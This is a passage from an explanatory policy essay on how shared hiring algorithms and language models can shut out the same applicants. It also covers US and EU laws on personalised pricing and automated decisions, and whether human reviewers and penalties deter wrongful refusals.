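This doesn't show that the rejections were mistakes. Someone unsuited to most of the jobs should be rejected more often than chance would predict, and the researchers didn't test whether the games predict how well people work. They found no such pattern in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, and they suggest that the pattern may be specific to centralised screening. But the applications in that experiment were designed to be about equally appealing, so there were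 no weak candidates for every company to reject, and the pattern would be much less likely to appear.

The applicants weren't completely shut out. When pymetrics ran 939 of them through 495 of its models, each applicant passed at least 52. Applicants would have to apply for about 25 related positions to bring their chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent. For most of the people affected, the harm was probably a longer job search.

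The risk also varied by race. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black people and 58.3% of those from white people. These rates pass the usual American test for discrimination, under which a group's success rate should be at least four fifths of the most successful group's. But when the researchers tested each position separately, about 11% of positions failed for Black applicants.

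Firms that use different language models may still reject the same people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, so better models won't necessarily solve the problem.

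Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 CVs, and simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none, though some of those applicants were probably a poor fit for the job.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, asked ten newer models to choose between pairs of fictitious applicants. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the rival. Early versions of the models excluded 5.6% of applicants, while the finished versions, which had extra training to make them more useful, excluded 17.3%.

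Most of the increase came from the finished models agreeing more about who was better qualified, which employers would welcome. But the models also excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones, although the CVs differed only in names and graduation dates. All ten models were small enough to run on a single chip, so the strongest current models may behave differently.

### Does sharing software shut more people out?

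*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that the worry about exclusion is mistaken when the number of jobs is fixed. If three people apply for two jobs, one will be left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. If the rankings are random, each person has a one in three chance of being left out in both cases. Good software should also change its rankings as people gain experience, so the same person needn't lose every year. And with only one algorithm to inspect, discrimination may be easier to find.

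Sharing a model can even help some applicants. In another simulation by Kim and colleagues, each firm could hire only one person. When all the firms used the same model, the people who got jobs ended up at firms they liked better, because the top candidates had more offers to choose from. Sending out many applications also gave people less of an advantage. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made someone about seven times as likely to get a job if firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely if they all used the same model.

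This is a strong reply about jobs, but it doesn't apply to most benefits, loans or insurance claims. Hedden and Raghavan accept that sharing an algorithm would leave more people with nothing if every firm hired anyone who scored above a fixed mark. They reject that assumption for hiring because it lets the number of jobs vary. But benefits are supposed to go to everyone who qualifies. If an agency wrongly refuses a disabled man, nobody else gets the benefit in his place. And if a lender and an insurer rely on the same false record about him, he can lose out with all three until someone corrects it.

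## What have lawmakers done, and does it change what firms do?

Lawmakers have passed many rules on AI pricing and automated decisions in the past few years, but there is little evidence so far that these rules have lowered prices or prevented wrongful refusals. Several of the American pricing laws haven't taken effect yet, and some let a firm escape a fine by stopping the practice once the authorities complain. For automated decisions, the usual remedy is human review, which helps only if the reviewer has the time and information to disagree with the software's output.

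### What breaking a rule costs

A firm that cares only about profit will break a rule if

extra profit > chance of a penalty × size of the penalty

New York City's council voted in November 2026 to ban personalised pricing, with fines of up to $1,000 per transaction, as Kim (2026) reports in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*. If a shop earned an extra $2 an order by personalising its prices, breaking the ban would be profitable unless the city fined at least one order in 500, even at the maximum fine. The city may struggle to detect that many violations, because customers rarely see what other people pay.

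Maryland's attorney general must give a firm 45 days to fix a violation and can't take action if it does, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026). A firm can therefore personalise its prices until it gets a letter, then stop and avoid the fine of up to $10,000 per violation. The attorney general's office said it would need a lawyer and a technologist to enforce the law, at about $325,000 a year, but the state's analysts weren't sure the office would get enough complaints to justify hiring them.

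### Telling customers

New York State took a milder approach. Since 10 November 2025, most businesses that use personal data to set someone's price have had to display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", according to Insurance Journal's *New York Law Requiring Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Goes Into Effect* (2025). The law, as published in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349-A*, exempts insurers, many financial firms and discounts for existing subscribers. It also lets taxi apps use a rider's location to calculate a fare from distance and time. As in Maryland, the attorney general must send a warning before going to court.

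A notice affects profit only if it drives customers away. Suppose a shop makes $10 per customer and could make $12 by personalising its prices. With the notice, personalising still raises profit unless at least one in six customers leave. Customers are less likely to leave if every rival displays the same notice.

New York's wording also doesn't tell customers whether the algorithm raised or lowered their price. Connecticut's notice, which some sellers must use from July 2027, is blunter: "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." But sellers don't need it for discounts, according to Inside Privacy's *Connecticut Enacts Omnibus Privacy Law*, so a seller could avoid showing it by setting a high list price and giving most customers a discount.

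Proskauer's *Your Data, Your Price* (2026) suggests that some New Yorkers may have been seeing the state's notice in food-delivery apps by March 2026. That is evidence that firms complied, but it doesn't show that prices fell. Lyft's drivers worked more hours after the company began showing them how it divided each fare, but Lyft started guaranteeing them a share of fares at the same time, so we can't tell how much the disclosure helped.

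### The FTC's proposed statement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, wants firms to disclose more than New York requires. *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (August 2026) says Congress hasn't given the FTC the power to ban personalized pricing outright. But the FTC can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to customers or competition.

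The FTC argues that people expect a shop to charge everyone the same, so a shop that secretly charges customers different prices is probably breaking the law. The shop should disclose that the price is personal, what the price is based on and what kinds of data it uses. Customers could then correct mistakes in the data, browse privately or shop elsewhere. The FTC's examples include a hotel charging someone more because they are travelling to a funeral, and a taxi app charging more for a trip to hospital because it infers from its data that there is a life-threatening emergency.

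The FTC takes no position on whether such prices would still be unfair if the hotel or the app disclosed them. Disclosure wouldn't help much in either example, since the customer can't easily wait or go elsewhere. The statement isn't binding, so the FTC would still have to prove in each case that a firm broke an existing law.

The FTC admits that the extent of personalised pricing "is not well understood" and that its effects on consumers are unclear. It cites some of the same research on ZipRecruiter, Liftago and competition that suggests the welfare effects are mixed. This uncertainty is a reasonable argument for disclosure, which would produce information as well as protect customers, but a weaker one for a general ban.

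### Bans

State legislators didn't wait for better evidence. They introduced over 40 bills on personalised and dynamic pricing in 2026, according to Consumer Federation of America's *Explaining Surveillance Pricing and Other Data-Driven Pricing Practices* (2026). The main bans differ in what they cover and when they start:

| Place | What the ban covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Food sold by large grocery stores and delivery apps | In force since 1 October 2026 |
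| Connecticut | Retailers and food-delivery services | Starts 1 July 2027 |
| New Jersey | Groceries and many household goods | Starts 1 August 2027 |
| Seattle | Groceries and other essentials | Mayor had signed it by 5 October 2026 |
| New York City | Businesses generally, online and in stores | Council passed it on 12 November 2026 |
| New York State | Sales online and in stores, with exceptions | Passed in June 2026; governor undecided on 19 November |

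Seattle was the first American city to pass such a ban, as Lynch (2026) reports in *Seattle Mayor Wilson signs first-of-its-kind grocery pricing law*. The vote in New York City was 44 to 5. Smalley (2026) reports in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* that supporters of the state bill fear Governor Kathy Hochul will weaken it even if she signs it, because New York's governors can negotiate changes to bills that have already passed.

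Maryland's ban on personalised pricing (which the law confusingly calls "dynamic pricing") has exceptions that could undo it. The law forbids grocers only from using personal data to set a *higher* price, and it doesn't define the normal price. A shop can therefore describe every price as a discount, as Consumer Reports points out. The law also exempts loyalty schemes, even if members pay more, and covers prices for individuals but not for narrow groups of similar customers. Pricing by group could leave customers worse off, since ZipRecruiter's customers sometimes did worse in simulations when the company could use only cruder data.

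New Jersey's law is stricter. Morgan Lewis' *New Jersey Enacts Fair Price Protection Act, Prohibiting 'Surveillance' Pricing for Groceries* (2026) explains that a discount must be a genuine reduction from a recent regular price. It must also be open on the same terms to everyone in a broad group, such as teachers, or to everyone who joins a loyalty scheme. Fines can reach $10,000 for a first offence and $20,000 after that. According to Skadden (2026), New Jersey is also the first state to let customers sue over personalised prices. This makes enforcement less dependent on the attorney general's budget.

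Even a strict ban on using personal data might not stop the price tests that prompted much of the concern. Greenberg Traurig's *Maryland Enacts Food-Sector Personalized Pricing Law* reports that supporters of the law cited Instacart. But Instacart said it had assigned shoppers to prices at random, in which case Maryland's ban probably wouldn't have covered its tests. A clause requiring retailers to keep each price the same for a whole business day might have stopped some tests by supermarkets, but legislators dropped it.

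Instacart ended its price tests in December 2025 without a ban in place, months before Maryland passed its law. Four days earlier, it had agreed to pay $60 million in refunds to settle an FTC lawsuit over alleged deceptive tactics. It is hard to tell how much of the decision was due to bad publicity and how much to fear of regulators.

Maryland's retailers said the law was unnecessary because they already charged everybody the same price. If that's true, the ban will cost them little and won't make groceries cheaper, but it could still discourage them from starting to charge customers different prices.

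### Would a ban take discounts from poorer customers?

The Business Council of New York State is running a six-figure campaign against the state bill and the city's ban. It says the bill would stop companies from giving some customers discounts based on their personal data. The office of Attorney General Letitia James, which helped write the bill, disputes this, as Clark (2026) reports in *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing*. In *Regulating Online Algorithmic Pricing*, Li (2025) says personalised prices can make products affordable for people on low incomes, and argues against both banning them and leaving them unregulated.

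A ban can remove discounts. If the seller with five possible buyers in the earlier example had to go back from two prices to one, buyers would gain $2 overall, but one would pay $2 more and another would no longer buy. Poor customers would lose if they had been getting the low price.

A shop can help poor customers without profiling them, for example by offering a discount to anyone who receives food aid. New Jersey's exception for broad groups would probably allow this. The discount would also help someone with little money whose shopping history suggests they would pay more, such as a parent who always buys the same baby formula. But customers would have to know about the discount and prove they qualify, while software can lower a price without anyone applying.

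Both sides therefore have a point, and the strength of each case depends on the product. A ban seems easier to defend for groceries, where people have long expected a single price, than for a product that many people can afford only at a discount. Firms can also sort customers without personal data. For example, Lyft and Uber can still offer a cheaper ride to anyone willing to wait.

### What the FTC may learn about prices and pay

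On 28 October 2026 the FTC ordered JetBlue, Delta, United, Lyft, Uber, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target to explain how they use personal data to set prices. Those that employ gig workers must also explain how they set individual workers' pay. *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies have 45 days to respond, until about 12 December.

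An earlier FTC inquiry, begun in 2024, questioned eight consultancies and software suppliers instead. The agency's current leadership closed it and now says the FTC "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions" from it. Maryland's legislative analysts had cited the inquiry as background to their state's ban. The inquiry found that suppliers could use details such as location and browsing history to set prices, but it is much harder to show how often shops did so.

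The new inquiry could help settle whether Uber offers drivers lower pay if they rarely turn down trips, but only if the FTC gets records of the actual offers. A description of the software wouldn't be enough, because a company can truthfully say that its formula ignores past rejections even if it uses something closely related to them.

The pricing bans protect customers, so they don't help drivers. The European Union has gone further on pay with its 2024 directive on platform work, which gives people who work through apps the right to an explanation and a human review of important automated decisions. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law, so its effects aren't known yet. British drivers have already used older privacy rights to get the records showing how their hourly pay had fallen, but getting the records didn't raise their pay.

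### Software that rivals share

Laws in New York State and California address pricing software that uses competitors' data, which bans on using customers' data don't cover. Since December 2025, New York has banned landlords from setting rents through software that coordinates prices among them. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers other industries too. It forbids firms to use or distribute a shared pricing algorithm as part of an anticompetitive agreement, or to pressure anyone into following the algorithm's recommendations. It also makes cases easier to bring, because a complaint no longer has to include facts ruling out the possibility that the firms acted independently.

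These laws mostly change the incentives of firms like RealPage and their clients. A landlord can still buy software that uses only that landlord's own records. California's law does little about a shop whose program instantly matches a rival's price, or about programs that separately learn to avoid price cuts, because those cases may involve no agreement and no shared software.

### Rights to an explanation and a human decision

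The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, another law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed. Safeguards are still required in these cases. For contracts and consent, they include the chance to get a human involved, give one's own view and contest the result.

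The word "solely" left a possible loophole. A bank refused a German woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A company therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by having another company act on its score. The Court left it to a German court to decide whether national law provided a valid exception.

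In a 2025 case about a phone company that had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month, the same court ruled that people are entitled to a clear explanation of how a system used their data. Handing over a complicated formula isn't enough. The ruling makes it harder for firms to keep their systems secret, but only when people ask for an explanation.

The GDPR's limits on personalised prices are less clear. Some lawyers think its existing rights are sufficient. Li argues that sellers can avoid much of the GDPR if they group people by apparent interests or circumstances without identifying them. For example, a website could charge more to anyone who behaves like a hurried traveller.

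American lenders have long had to give reasons. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company that refuses someone or charges them more because of a credit report must tell them so, and they can then get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes. The FTC follows this approach in its pricing statement. The approach works much better for errors in the data than for errors in the model, because an applicant can't see the model's errors in the report.

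### Duties before anyone complains

Other laws are meant to prevent mistakes. The EU's AI Act classes many systems for hiring, credit and public benefits as high-risk. Their suppliers must manage risks, check data quality and design the systems so that people can oversee them. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

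Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in important decisions in 2024, then in 2025 postponed its start from February to June 2026. Even on the original timetable, the law would not have had long enough to show whether it reduced errors. Connecticut has required impact assessments for some kinds of profiling since 1 July 2026, according to Proskauer's *From Data Brokers to DNA* (2026). An assessment adds a cost before a firm uses a system, but that cost doesn't rise with the number of people the system wrongly refuses.

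Since January 2025, California has allowed only a doctor or another qualified professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary for a health insurer, and has required software used in these reviews to consider the patient's own circumstances, not just data about a group. Arizona has required a medical director to review such refusals individually since July 2026.

The cost of these rules to an insurer depends on how long the doctor spends on each case. At $200 an hour, five minutes of a doctor's time costs about $17, while the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on each refusal would cost about 7 cents. A law that requires a doctor to make the decision but doesn't ensure that the doctor examines the case may barely change the insurer's financial incentives.

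### Do human reviewers catch the mistakes?

Human reviewers sometimes catch an automated tool's mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied call workers who decided which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault had made their risk tool display some wrong scores. The workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had the details of the call and other records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit.

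But in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded from earlier research that people mostly can't provide the oversight required. They struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, and may follow bad advice or override good advice. Green warns that requiring oversight can make a faulty system look acceptable and shift the blame to the reviewer.

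These results are compatible because the call workers had their own information, whereas a reviewer who sees only a score or a summary has little reason to disagree with it. The Texas figures from Medicare's WISeR pilot also suggest that physicians may correct many initial decisions. A legal right to "human review" could mean review by someone with their own information or by someone who sees only the score or summary.

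Regulators could test whether a firm's reviewers actually check refusals or just sign them. They could mix some cases that experts know to be valid into the refusals that reviewers see, and measure how many the reviewers approve. If reviewers approve 60 out of 100, they are checking the cases, but if they approve only six, they are mostly signing refusals without checking them.

### Making wrongful refusals expensive

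Liability can change a firm's calculation without telling it how to make decisions. But it takes a very large penalty if few people appeal. Take the earlier insurer, which saves $1,000 by refusing a valid claim but pays $1,200 if the patient appeals. Adding a penalty for each successful appeal gives

expected cost of a wrongful refusal = share who appeal × ($1,200 + penalty)

If 10% of patients appeal, the penalty must be more than $8,800 to make the refusal unprofitable. If only 0.2% appeal, it must be almost $500,000. Tripling the $1,000 would be far too little in both cases. A regulator that audits refusals at random can use much smaller penalties, because it finds more of the mistakes.

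Lawmakers can also limit what people earn by denying coverage. A federal rule forbids private health plans from basing claims reviewers' pay or promotion on how likely they are to support a denial. The rule doesn't protect patients in WISeR, a Medicare program whose contractors earn a share of the spending they avert.

A flat fee for each request would remove that reward, but the contractor would then earn most by deciding as quickly as possible. Medicare could avoid this by deducting money from the fee for mistakes that auditors find in a random sample of both refusals and approvals.
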